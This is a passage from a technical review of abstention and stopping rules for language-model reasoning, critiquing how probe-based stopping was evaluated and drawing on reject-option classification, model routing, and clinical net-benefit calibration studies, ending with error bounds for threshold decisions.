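| Phi-3, GSM8K | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

On GSM8K, the highest selective accuracy comes with by far the lowest reward, because 86–87% of the stopped traces would have been correct. No operator with r = 0.5 should aim for 90% abstention there, but an operator who looks only at selective accuracy cannot see this. On OlympiadBench, the rule clearly beats never stopping, though most of that gain comes simply from abstaining on hard problems, since abstaining on everything would earn 0.50.

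The lead over the baselines is also smaller when measured in J. At equal abstention rates, the difference in J between two methods is their coverage times the difference in their selective accuracy. At 10% coverage, selective accuracies of 64% and 34% for Phi-3 give a difference of 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 per problem, and 91% and 75% for Qwen give 0.016.

Davidov and colleagues also report the share of stopped traces that would have failed, 1 − s, and find it higher for the stopping rule than for any baseline. But at a given abstention rate, p and S determine s, so a method with higher selective accuracy must also have a higher share of failing traces among those it stops. This result is therefore not independent evidence beyond the accuracy comparison.

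### Checks in which the threshold moves with the estimates

Davidov and colleagues tested whether a threshold carries over to new problems by splitting the test set into random halves, choosing T on one half and measuring the abstention rate on the other. Over 20 splits for each of the five probes, the measured rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

An operator with a limited budget for fallbacks needs this kind of stability, but it depends on the number of traces and hardly at all on the probe. Even if the probe output random numbers, a threshold above the lowest 30% in one half would be above roughly 30% in the other. With 1,400 traces in each half, the average error of these random thresholds over all target rates would also be about 1.2 points. Since both halves come from the same test set, the check can't show what happens when the problems change.

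The next check rescales the estimates. The rule stops a trace if its lowest estimate is below a threshold T, so an operator who wants to stop 30% of traces sorts the held-out traces by their lowest estimate and places T just above the bottom 30%. As with one-off decisions, squaring every estimate then doesn't affect the results, because the threshold moves to T² and the rule stops the same traces at the same tokens. Davidov and colleagues tried the square, the square root and the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−5(v − 0.5))), and the selective accuracies were identical. This follows from the arithmetic, so a difference would have indicated a mistake in the code.

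The argument needs the operator to refit T. If T stays where it was, the rescaling moves the true value at which the rule stops:

| Rescaling of an exact estimate | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Square root | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With r = T = 0.5 and squared estimates, the system stops traces with values of up to 0.71 and loses up to 0.21 on each compared with letting it finish. The S-shaped curve does no harm at 0.5, but only because it crosses the diagonal there. Its output never goes above 0.92, so a system with T = 0.95 would abstain on every problem.

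The argument also holds only if the rescaling is the same at every token and for every question. Suppose trace A dips to a value of 0.60 at token 20 and then recovers to 0.90, while trace B stays at 0.90 until it falls to 0.50 at token 200. With exact estimates, a threshold T between 0.50 and 0.60 stops only B. Now suppose the probe outputs the square of the value for the first 100 tokens and the exact value afterwards. The lowest estimates become 0.36 for A and 0.50 for B, so no single T stops B without also stopping A, even though the estimates at any one token still put the two traces in the right order.

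Such a distortion is quite plausible, because the extra weight of long traces in training can push early estimates down more than late ones. All three rescalings apply equally to every estimate, so they can't test for this or for a bias that differs between types of problem.

### Inferring the fallback reward from the results

Measuring J requires a value for the fallback reward r. Davidov and colleagues first chose T for each abstention rate, then found the r that corresponds to that T, given that the estimates are somewhat miscalibrated. This r is the true probability of success at the point where the rule stops, which they estimated by *isotonic regression*. This method fits the non-decreasing curve from estimates to outcomes that has the smallest squared error.

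Seven stopped traces, ordered from lowest to highest estimate at the stop, might have had the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 if they had finished. A non-decreasing curve can't follow the drop from 1 to 0 in the third and fourth places, so the method replaces both values with their average, 0.5. It also replaces the last three with their average, 0.67. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67. T lies just above the highest of the seven estimates, so the inferred fallback reward is the last fitted value, 0.67.

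Davidov and colleagues repeat the fit for every abstention rate and compute J with the inferred reward. They find that the rule's J is above the inferred reward and every baseline in all settings, and that its advantage over never stopping grows with the abstention rate.

The comparison with never stopping is much weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging within groups doesn't change the overall mean, so the fitted values have the same mean as the outcomes, which is s (3/7 = 0.43 in the example). The last fitted value is the highest, so it is at least s. The gain over never stopping is α × (r − s), which can't be negative when r is inferred in this way. Even a rule that stopped traces at random would show a gain of zero or slightly more. If the operator fits the curve on one set of traces and measures J on another, only sampling error can make the gain negative. The advantage is also expected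 to grow with the abstention rate, because raising T increases α and usually the inferred reward too.

The other two comparisons could have failed. J exceeds the inferred reward only if the answered traces are correct more often than those the rule only just stopped. A probe that ranked traces at random would achieve this only by luck. The lead over the baselines also reflects better ranking.

None of these tests covers a fallback reward that the operator fixed beforehand. Suppose abstaining earns r = 0.5, the operator sets the threshold at T = 0.5, and the probe outputs the square of the true value. The system stops 30% of traces, of which 65% would have succeeded, and 95% of its answers are right. The operator earns 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815, less than the 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.86 from never stopping. Isotonic regression would hide this loss. It would give an estimated reward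 of about 0.70, the true success rate just below the threshold, so J would come out at 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.875.

The fitted curve would be more useful if the operator applied it before deployment. The operator could use it to convert their chosen r into a threshold on the estimate, then measure J at that r on a separate set of traces. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge "room for improvement" when the operator specifies r directly.

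### Adding noise

Unlike rescaling, noise can change the order of the traces. Davidov and colleagues added normally distributed noise with mean zero to the estimates, measuring its size in standard deviations of the traces' lowest estimates. On GSM8K, selective accuracy fell by about 1–2% with noise of one standard deviation and by 7–9% with two. Results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise. In every setting, the noisy rule remained more accurate than never stopping.

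Davidov and colleagues call the GSM8K results "highly robust", which is fair for one unit of noise but not for two. Base accuracy on GSM8K is already 87–88%, and the rule raises it to 99% at most, a gain of no more than 11 or 12 points. A drop of 7–9 points would remove more than half of that. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3 gains up to 48 points, so losing the same share of the gain would mean a much larger drop. Davidov and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity on OlympiadBench to values that leave less margin before noise changes the ranking. Separating this explanation from the difference in scale would require comparing the share of the gain lost on each dataset.

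The test adds noise to a learned estimate that already has errors, so it measures the effect of making the probe worse. It can't show how much the probe's existing errors reduce accuracy.

### One draw per trace or one per token

Davidov and colleagues don't state whether they drew the noise once per trace or separately at each token. For a rule that checks at every token, this choice can matter more than the size of the noise.

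Suppose a 100-token trace has a true value of 0.6 throughout, the system checks the estimate at every token with T = 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. At a single check, the estimate falls below T if the noise is more than two standard deviations below zero, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the noise is the same at every token, the chance of a wrong stop is still 2.3%. If it is independent at each token, the trace passes all 100 checks with probability 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the system wrongly stops it about 90% of the time. If the noise changes every 20 tokens, there are five independent draws and an 11% chance of a wrong stop.

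These figures assume a fixed T. An operator who refits T to reach a target abstention rate would notice the extra stops and lower T. In the example, lowering T to 0.425 brings the chance of a wrong stop over 100 independent checks back down to 2.3%.

Drawing fresh noise at each token harms the stopping rule far more than drawing it once per trace when T is fixed, but less when the operator refits T. The lowest of 100 independent draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, but it varies from trace to trace by only about 0.43 standard deviations. If every trace has 100 tokens and a value that stays constant throughout, refitting T cancels the shift that all traces share, and only the smaller variation can change their ranking. With one draw per trace, the full standard deviation remains after refitting. If Davidov and colleagues drew the noise at each token, their small losses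 on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence about the effect of errors that persist through a trace.

Refitting also can't correct for differences in length. The lowest of 400 noise draws is about 3.0 standard deviations below zero, so the rule is more likely to stop a 400-token trace than a 100-token trace with the same value. Because wrong traces tend to be longer, the noise would make the rule stop more of them just for their length, which would hide some of the damage. The same noise would do more harm on problems where long traces are often right.

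The remedy also depends on the kind of noise. If the system averages the last four estimates before comparing them with T, the standard deviation of independent noise halves to 0.025. The value of 0.6 is then four standard deviations above T = 0.5, and the chance of a wrong stop over 100 tokens falls from 90% to at most 0.3%. Averaging also delays the stop by a few tokens when the value really drops, and it does not reduce an error that lasts for the whole trace.

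### The worst that a small error can do

Tests with random noise measure the average damage from errors. Einbinder and colleagues instead calculate the worst case for errors of at most η. Their method redraws any token that takes the value below a threshold c, so errors this small can only change the decision for tokens whose value is within η of c. Suppose that at some point in a text the model gives a probability of 0.70 to tokens with values well above c, 0.10 to tokens just above it, 0.05 to tokens just below it, and 0.15 to the rest. An exact filter samples from the first two groups, whose total probability is 0.80. The most harmful error makes the filter reject the second group, which changes 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% of the draws. If no token had a value within η of c, the same error would change nothing.

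This result concerns the choice of one token, and differences can build up over a response. For stopping, an operator can apply the same idea to whole traces. If every estimate is within η of the true value, the estimated and true values can disagree about whether to stop a trace only if its lowest estimate is within η of T. For example, if 8% of held-out traces have a lowest estimate within 0.05 of T, errors of up to 0.05 can change the outcome only on those traces, whether the errors are independent, shared or biased. The operator still needs some reason to believe that no error exceeds 0.05, and adding noise doesn't provide one.

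### A routing study that adds noise to the truth

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, also inject noise, but they add it to true scores and use the noisy scores in every method they compare. They study two ways of choosing between language models. *Routing* picks one model for each question before running any. *Cascading* runs the models in order, usually from cheap to expensive, and stops when an answer looks good enough. Like the stopping rule, a cascade checks repeatedly, but in a cascade a high estimate ends the process.

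Dekoninck and colleagues use RouterBench, a collection of questions from seven benchmarks with recorded answers from eleven models. They add normally distributed noise to each answer's score, which lies between 0 and 1, and then use about 2,000 examples to fit a straight line that predicts the score from the noisy signal. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, 1.6 or 2.4 for estimates made before running a model, and half as much for estimates made afterwards. This noise is severe. If half the answers score 1 and half score 0, the correlation between the score and the signal from before the run is 0.64 at the lowest noise level and only 0.20 at the highest.

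They measure performance as the area under the curve of quality against cost, in per cent. These are the results with all eleven models:

| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models regardless of the question | 70.51 | 70.51 | 70.51 |
| Routing | 83.30 | 74.50 | 72.52 |
| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 84.25 | 73.75 | 69.74 |
| Cascade routing | 87.30 | 77.54 | 74.24 |

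Cascade routing is their own method. It chooses freely which model to run next and updates its estimates after each answer.

The threshold cascade outperforms routing at low noise, but routing does better at medium noise. At high noise, the cascade does worse than a mixture that doesn't take the question into account. Part of that drop is due to the cost estimates, which Dekoninck and colleagues also make useless at that level. The reversal at medium noise is still a reason for caution about the stopping rule. Davidov and colleagues compare their noisy rule with never stopping, so their test can't show whether a single check would outperform it if both used equally noisy estimates.

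With five models, Dekoninck and colleagues also separately vary the noise in estimates made before and after running a model. Noise in the earlier estimates mainly worsens routing, while noise in the later ones mainly worsens cascading. Cascade routing can use whichever estimate is better, and it beats routing by up to 12.3 points and cascading by up to 8.8.

Dekoninck and colleagues then replace the artificial noise with real estimators based on the probabilities that models assign to their own answers. On these benchmarks, cascade routing beats the other strategies by at most 1.2 points. They liken the gains over the simple mixture to those in very noisy RouterBench runs, which suggests that even their noisiest settings are plausible. Davidov and colleagues do not relate the size of their noise to the errors of an actual probe.

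### What a fuller test would vary

A fuller test of the stopping rule would fix r before the results are known, set T = r, and report J on held-out traces, both with the raw estimates and after a correction fitted on separate data. It would then repeat the measurement with T refitted to a target abstention rate. Comparing the results for T = r with those for the refitted T would show how much the operator relies on the estimates' numerical values rather than only their order.

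The noise should vary in duration as well as size, lasting for one token, a stretch of tokens or the whole trace. The test should also include biases that affect only early tokens, only long traces or only one type of problem, because refitting the threshold can't remove these. All the baselines should go through the same tests, and one of them should be a check of the finished answer.

To choose realistic errors, an experimenter needs to know how wrong actual probes are. The best reference is the true value at individual points in a trace, which can be estimated by sampling many continuations from each point. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses success rates measured this way to train some of its probes on newer reasoning models. The measurement takes a lot of compute, since at a value of 0.5, 20 continuations give a standard error of 0.11,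 and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100. But a few hundred points would reveal a general bias, and several points from the same trace would show whether errors persist from token to token.

The choice of problems and models also matters. Davidov and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, then tested each on the other dataset without retraining. The GSM8K probe ranked OlympiadBench traces almost as well as the probe trained there, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. Both transferred probes beat every baseline. But plotting selective accuracy against the abstention rate tests only the ranking, so an estimate of 0.7 may still mean different things on the two datasets. Both datasets also consist of maths problems, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other subjects.

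They also applied the rule to toxic text. They trained the probe on 500 sentence openings and tested it on another 500, with Claude judging whether each completed sentence was toxic. At 30% abstention, Claude judged none of the remaining responses toxic, whereas the best baseline needed 60% abstention to achieve the same. With about 350 responses left, a true rate of up to roughly 0.9% would be compatible with this result. The responses were also only a sentence long, so the rule had few chances to stop one by mistake. The difference between lasting and momentary errors would matter most for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens for a single problem.

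## Biased probabilities at a threshold: land-cover images and medical risk models

Unlike random noise, a bias shifts a whole group of estimates in the same direction, so an operator who can identify the group can correct for it. In image classification, the direction of the bias can differ between classes, in which case no single threshold works for all of them. In medicine, a distortion shared by all estimates can make using a risk model worse than using none.

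### Chow's rule with several classes

Suppose a classifier assigns each pixel of an aerial image to one of several crops. It outputs a probability for every class and picks the most probable class, so V is the true probability of that class. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), rejects a pixel if its highest class probability is below a threshold T. If the probabilities are exact, no other rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors, because Chow's rule rejects the pixels most likely to be misclassified.

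Because the rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below T, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) proposes a method that avoids estimating the probabilities.

### One threshold per class

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, consider two overlapping classes. They assume that the estimated probabilities are accurate where the classes are well separated, but too high for one class and too low for the other where they overlap. They make the argument with a diagram, but a numerical example is also easy to follow. Suppose the best rule accepts pixels with a true probability of at least 0.80, and near this level the classifier overestimates the probability of sugar beet by 0.10 and underestimates that of potatoes by 0.10.

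| Threshold on the estimate | Lowest true probability accepted as sugar beet | Lowest true probability accepted as potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for both | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 for both | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 for both | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 for sugar beet, 0.70 for potatoes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Any single threshold is wrong for at least one crop. With a threshold of 0.80 for both, the classifier accepts beet pixels that are right 70% of the time and rejects potato pixels that would be right almost 90% of the time. Rejecting one of those beet pixels and accepting one of those potato pixels instead would leave the reject rate unchanged and add almost 0.2 correct answers on average. Such swaps stop helping only when the least certain accepted pixels have the same true probability of being right in both classes, as in the last row.

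Fumera and Roli also proved that, for any reject rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This follows because setting all the class thresholds to the same number gives Chow's rule. The best class thresholds therefore can't do worse on the data used to fit them, whether or not the probabilities are biased. But they recover the best reject region, as in the example, only if the estimates still rank the pixels correctly within each predicted class.

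The experiment used images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with measurements from six optical bands and nine radar channels. Fumera and colleagues selected 10,944 pixels from five classes (sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots) and split them at random into 5,124 for training and 5,820 for testing. They trained a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each pixel with the 21 most similar training pixels.

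To find the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues started with values too low to reject anything. At each step, their algorithm tried raising each threshold by various amounts and kept the change that added the most accuracy per additional rejection. This search doesn't always find the best combination, but the class thresholds still gave the nearest-neighbour classifier higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every reject rate from 0 to 20%. The neural network's results were similar. They show these results as curves, without a table of the differences.

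They fitted the thresholds for both rules on the test data, which is a weakness because five adjustable thresholds can fit more of the chance variation in a dataset than one can. Suppose each of the five classes has 20 borderline pixels with a true probability of 0.80, and the rule must reject 20 of these 100 pixels. Any choice of 20 loses 16 correct answers in expectation. But one class will do worst by chance, with about 14 correct on average, and the fitted thresholds will reject that class. This keeps about two more correct answers on the test data, but the improvement disappears on new data.

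The nearest-neighbour result may also have another cause. If the classifier uses the plain share of the 21 neighbours as its probability, the highest of the five shares can take only 17 values, from 5/21 to 21/21. A single threshold can therefore produce only about 17 reject rates, while five thresholds can be combined in many ways to match a given reject budget more closely. This finer control could account for some of the gain even if the probabilities were unbiased.

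Class thresholds also need more labelled data. To choose between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80, the operator must know how often cases with estimates between those values are right. With 100 such cases and a success rate of 0.78, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. If the cases are split evenly among five classes, each class has 20 and the standard error is about 9 points. Separate thresholds are therefore worth fitting only if the biases differ between classes by more than this, and the operator should measure the gain on data not used in the fitting.

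### Thresholds from the ROC curve

With two classes, an operator can read both thresholds off a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. For example, a network might score patients from 0 to 1 for diabetes. For any cut-off, the true positive rate is the share of diabetic patients who score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who do. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all cut-offs. It runs from the bottom left, where no patient scores above the cut-off, to the top right, where every patient does. If the network ranked patients at random, the curve would follow the diagonal.

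The slope of the ROC curve, combined with the class sizes, gives the actual probability of diabetes for patients in a range of scores. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000), lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the true positive rate from 0.27 to 0.50 and the false positive rate from 0.02 to 0.10. Scores in this range therefore cover 23% of the diabetic patients and 8% of the healthy ones, a ratio of 2.9. The dataset has 268 diabetic and 500 healthy patients, so the odds of diabetes in this range are 2.9 × 268/500 = 1.55. This is a probability of 61%, so the network's scores of 0.70 to 0.90 are too high.

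Tortorella's rule uses two cut-offs. It classifies patients below the lower one as healthy and those above the upper one as diabetic, and it rejects the rest. In one of the cost settings, a correct diagnosis of diabetes earns 50 and a correct all-clear 25, while a false alarm loses 100, a missed case 200 and a rejection 12.5. If p is the probability of diabetes, diagnosing it beats rejecting when

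50p − 100(1 − p) > −12.5,

or p > 0.583. The same calculation for the all-clear gives p < 0.167. With exact scores, these would be the two cut-offs. According to the curve, however, scores between 0.30 and 0.70 correspond to a probability of only 51%, so the upper cut-off has to be 0.70. The lower one comes out at 0.10.

Tortorella replaces the curve with its convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging line around it, before measuring the slopes. This merges neighbouring ranges of scores whose observed rates are in the wrong order, much as isotonic regression does.

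Tortorella chose the cut-offs on one set of patients and tested them on another, which avoids the main weakness of the land-cover experiment. But each set had only about 77 patients, and the published comparison wrongly weights the results for diabetic and healthy patients by how common each group is only when calculating utilities without rejection. In the three cost settings where rejection can help, Tortorella reports utilities of 16.1, −4.0 and −26.1 with rejection, against 9.2, −7.2 and −40.0 without. Applying the weights to the published rates gives 5.0, −3.9 and −10.7 with rejection. Rejection then helps in two settings and hurts in one, though with so few patients the loss may be due to chance.

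That experiment doesn't include Chow's rule. Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella compared it with the ROC rule in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) and concluded that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable. Santos-Pereira and Pires showed in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) that the two rules are equivalent in theory once Chow's rule allows different costs for different errors. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Guan, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the ROC rule did better on real data.

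The ROC rule's advantage comes from the labelled cases used to draw the curve. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so a uniform rescaling doesn't affect it, and it takes the probabilities from observed outcomes. An operator could use the same labels to correct the scores and then apply Chow's rule, so comparing the two rules largely means comparing raw and corrected probabilities.

### Net benefit and four kinds of miscalibration

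Doctors often apply a fixed threshold to a model's estimate of a patient's risk. Someone who would accept up to five biopsies to find one cancer should have a biopsy if the risk is at least 20%. At this threshold, one true positive is worth four false positives. *Net benefit* uses this exchange rate to score a model. If t is the threshold and N the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives/N − false positives/N × t/(1 − t).

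Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit if t is below the event rate (the share of patients who have the disease) and a negative one if t is above it.

Net benefit carries over exactly to abstention if the "event" is a correct answer, "treating" means giving the answer, and t = r. It then equals (J − r)/(1 − r), so it ranks policies in the same order as the expected reward J. Treating everyone corresponds to always answering, and treating no one to always abstaining.

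Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated how miscalibration affects net benefit. Each simulated patient had one measurement, which followed a normal distribution with a higher mean among patients with the disease. They calculated the exact risks and then distorted them according to

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(estimated risk),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). With b = 1, a negative a means that the model overestimates every risk, and a positive a means that it underestimates every risk. A slope b below 1 is *overfitting*: the estimates are too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high. A slope above 1 is *underfitting*, where the estimates are too close to the event rate. For overfitting and underfitting, they adjusted a to keep the average estimate correct. None of the distortions changes the ranking of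 the patients.

They varied the event rate, the strength of the measurement and the size of the distortion, with 500,000 patients per setting. The following table gives the net benefit, calculated directly from the normal distributions, for an event rate of 20% and a measurement whose means differ by one standard deviation.

| Estimates | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.126 | 0.014 |
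| Overestimation (a = −1) | 0.117 | −0.041 |
| Underestimation (a = 1) | 0.103 | 0.004 |
| Overfitting (b = 0.25) | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| Underfitting (b = 2) | 0.118 | 0.003 |
| Treat everyone | 0.111 | −0.600 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Every distortion lowers the net benefit, but only some make the model worse than a default policy. At t = 0.5, a model that overestimates risk does worse than treating no one, and at t = 0.1, one that underestimates it does worse than treating everyone. An overfitted model does worse than the default at both thresholds, while an underfitted model does so at neither. Throughout Van Calster and Vickers's simulations, models did worse than the default only when they overestimated risk at a threshold above the event rate or underestimated it at a threshold below. Better discrimination between sick and healthy patients reduced the damage, as did a threshold close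 to the event rate.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above t, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the others is below t. For abstention, this means selective accuracy must be above r and the success rate of the declined cases must be below r, as with the stopping rule.

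The conditions explain why underfitting is harmless in this sense. Suppose t is above the event rate. An underfitted model pulls high risks down towards the event rate, so a patient whose estimate still exceeds t has a true risk even further above it. Every treatment is therefore justified, although the model misses other patients who should be treated. Overestimation, by contrast, selects patients whose true risk is below t.

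Calibration would guarantee that a model does at least as well as every default policy, but in these cases the model does worse than at least one. The distorted models in the table rank patients exactly as well as the exact model, yet some lose this guarantee because t comes from the doctor's preferences and doesn't move with the estimates. In terms of abstention at r = 0.5, the net benefit of −0.041 means an expected reward of 0.479, whereas abstaining on every case would earn 0.5.

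Real models fail in the same way. Van Calster and Vickers fitted a model to predict whether the tissue remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. They used data from 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and then applied the model to 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The model was overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.53. It did worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. Correcting the estimates removed both failures, but the correction was based on the same 315 patients, so this doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

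They also cite a British validation of the Framingham score for cardiovascular risk. The score overestimated risk in patients whose event rates were 6.6% for women and 8.7% for men, and using it was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above.

Sometimes the training procedure creates the bias. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for a rare complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. Its developers had added extra copies of the rare cases to the training data, so the number of actual cases was only 5.4% of the number the model predicted. Shifting the intercept brought this ratio to 1.00 and left the slope at 0.94. A probe trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces would have a similar bias if the traces in use were mostly correct or mostly incorrect.

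An estimate can beat both defaults and still need correction. At t = 0.1 in the table, the overestimating model still beats treating everyone, but by less than half the exact model's margin. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues therefore also call miscalibration harmful if correcting it would substantially increase the net benefit.

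### A probe whose bias depends on the subject

A probe that is 0.10 too high on algebra and 0.10 too low on geometry has the same problem as the crop classifier. With r = 0.6, the operator should set T = 0.70 for algebra and T = 0.50 for geometry. Separate thresholds are possible because the subject is available before the system answers or abstains, but they require enough labelled problems near the threshold in each subject.

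Pooled data can hide such biases, so *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives equal weight to each of its six domains, which differ greatly in difficulty. Similarly, Hoessly notes that a calibrated model does at least as well as a default policy overall but can do worse within a subgroup.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can't fix a poor confidence ranking within a group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares classifiers on online comments that refer to different identity groups. In the subgroup labelled "white", the error rate among answered comments stayed at 14% or more no matter how many comments the system declined. Many of the errors had high confidence, so raising the threshold for this group would mostly remove correct answers.

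If the operator limits only the overall abstention rate, the refusals may also fall mainly on one group. In a test by Guan and colleagues on data about abalone, a shellfish, a method with an overall limit of 30% rejected 73% of the rarer class and 27% of the more common one. Their own method, which limited each class to 30%, rejected 28% and 29%. Equal limits for each subject might be fairer to a tutoring service's students, but they would lower the expected reward if one subject had more problems worth refusing.

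### Bias that depends on difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eleven models for this "hard-easy effect" and describes regression to the mean as the simplest explanation. Under this explanation, if confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it can't fall as far as accuracy does on the hardest questions.

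A calibrated probe can show the same pattern. Suppose half the problems have a value of 0.90 and half a value of 0.40, but the probe outputs 0.65 for all of them. With r = 0.6, the system answers every problem and scores 0.65 on average, more than it would by abstaining. On the hard half, however, it scores 0.40 when it could have scored 0.60 by abstaining.

If the problems come with a difficulty label, such as "olympiad", the operator can set T above 0.65 for those problems and abstain on them, which raises the average reward to 0.75. Without a label, no threshold can separate the two halves. Sorting the problems afterwards by whether the model solved them can't replace the label, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is too high for the failures and too low for the successes.

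*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. On such questions, any increase in confidence raises the calibration error. The result shows that longer reasoning made the models more confident in their mistakes, but not how it changed their confidence on questions they got right, which an operator also needs to know.

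### Bias that depends on the position in the text

A stopping rule can use a different threshold at each stage of a trace. This solves the problem with the probe that squares the value for the first 100 tokens only. No single T could let a trace that dips to 0.60 early continue and still stop one that falls to 0.50 late, because the probe outputs 0.36 for the first and 0.50 for the second. With T = 0.30 for the first 100 tokens and T = 0.55 after that, the rule stops only the second trace.

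To set such thresholds, an operator has to compare estimates with outcomes separately by position. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) recommends a similar check for whole answers, which is to measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each reasoning budget. An average gap of zero isn't enough here, because an overfitted probe's estimates can be right on average but wrong near r.

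Position is also correlated with difficulty. Only long traces reach token 1,000, and these are more often wrong, so a probe may look biased at late positions simply because the problems are harder. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could predict correctness from the first few tokens, and their performance stayed stable along the trace once the problems were balanced for difficulty. An operator should compare positions within the same traces, or among problems of similar difficulty, before deciding that the threshold needs to change with position.

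A thousand traces of 500 tokens provide half a million estimates but only a thousand outcomes, because all the tokens in a trace share one final answer. If the operator fitted a separate threshold for each combination of five subjects, three difficulty levels and four stretches of text, there would be 60 thresholds. Each would depend on the outcomes of at most 67 traces on average, and only some of those traces would have estimates close to the threshold.

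## How much reward can wrong decisions cost: two error bounds

Some error remains even after an operator corrects a probe group by group, and two bounds limit how much reward that error can lose. Herbei and Wegkamp's 2006 bound depends on how often the estimate is far off and how many cases lie near the threshold. In a 2026 result on language-model agents, each estimate has an error band, and the system acts only when the whole band is on one side of the threshold. Both bounds apply to rules that decide once per case, not to a system that decides again at every token, where a tiny error can lose far more.

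### Rare large errors and cases near the threshold

In *Classification with Reject Option* (2006), Herbei and Wegkamp study a classifier that picks one of two classes or rejects the case. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, with d at most 1/2, so r = 1 − d. The expected loss is then 1 − J, and any excess loss lowers the expected reward by the same amount. If q is the true probability of class 1, the best rule picks class 1 when q is above 1 − d, picks class 0 when q is below d, and otherwise rejects.

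Theorem 2 of the paper covers a classifier that applies this rule to an estimate q̂. Up to a constant factor, its excess cost is at most

P(|q̂ − q| > δ) + δ × [P(|q − d| ≤ δ) + P(|q − (1 − d)| ≤ δ)]

for any δ > 0. The brackets contain two probabilities because the rule has two cut-offs.

A service that either gives the model's answer or passes the problem on has a single cut-off, at V = r. Compared with using the exact value, a service that applies the threshold r to V̂ loses at most

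max(r, 1 − r) × P(|V̂ − V| > δ) + δ × P(|V − r| ≤ δ).

The proof splits wrong decisions by the size of the error, |V̂ − V|. A wrong decision loses |V − r| and happens only if r lies between V̂ and V, so the loss is at most the error. If the error is at most δ, then V is within δ of r and the loss is at most δ, so these cases contribute at most the second term. If the error is larger than δ, the loss is still at most max(r, 1 − r) because V lies between 0 and 1, so these cases contribute at most the first term.

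Suppose r = 0.8, 5% of the errors are larger than 0.05, and 10% of the problems have values within 0.05 of r. The bound is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.045. The rare large errors contribute 0.040 of this, and the problems near the threshold contribute 0.005.

The bound holds for every δ, so the operator can use whichever gives the lowest result. The table extends the example to other choices.

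| δ | Errors larger than δ | Values within δ of r | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30% | 4% | 0.241 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 20% | 0.028 |
| 0.20 | 0% | 40% | 0.080 |

Even the best of these is pessimistic, because the first term counts every large error as the worst possible mistake. With r = 0.8, that mistake is answering a problem the model has no chance of solving, which loses 0.8. An underestimate can lose at most 0.2, so if all the large errors were underestimates, the first term at δ = 0.05 would shrink from 0.040 to 0.010.

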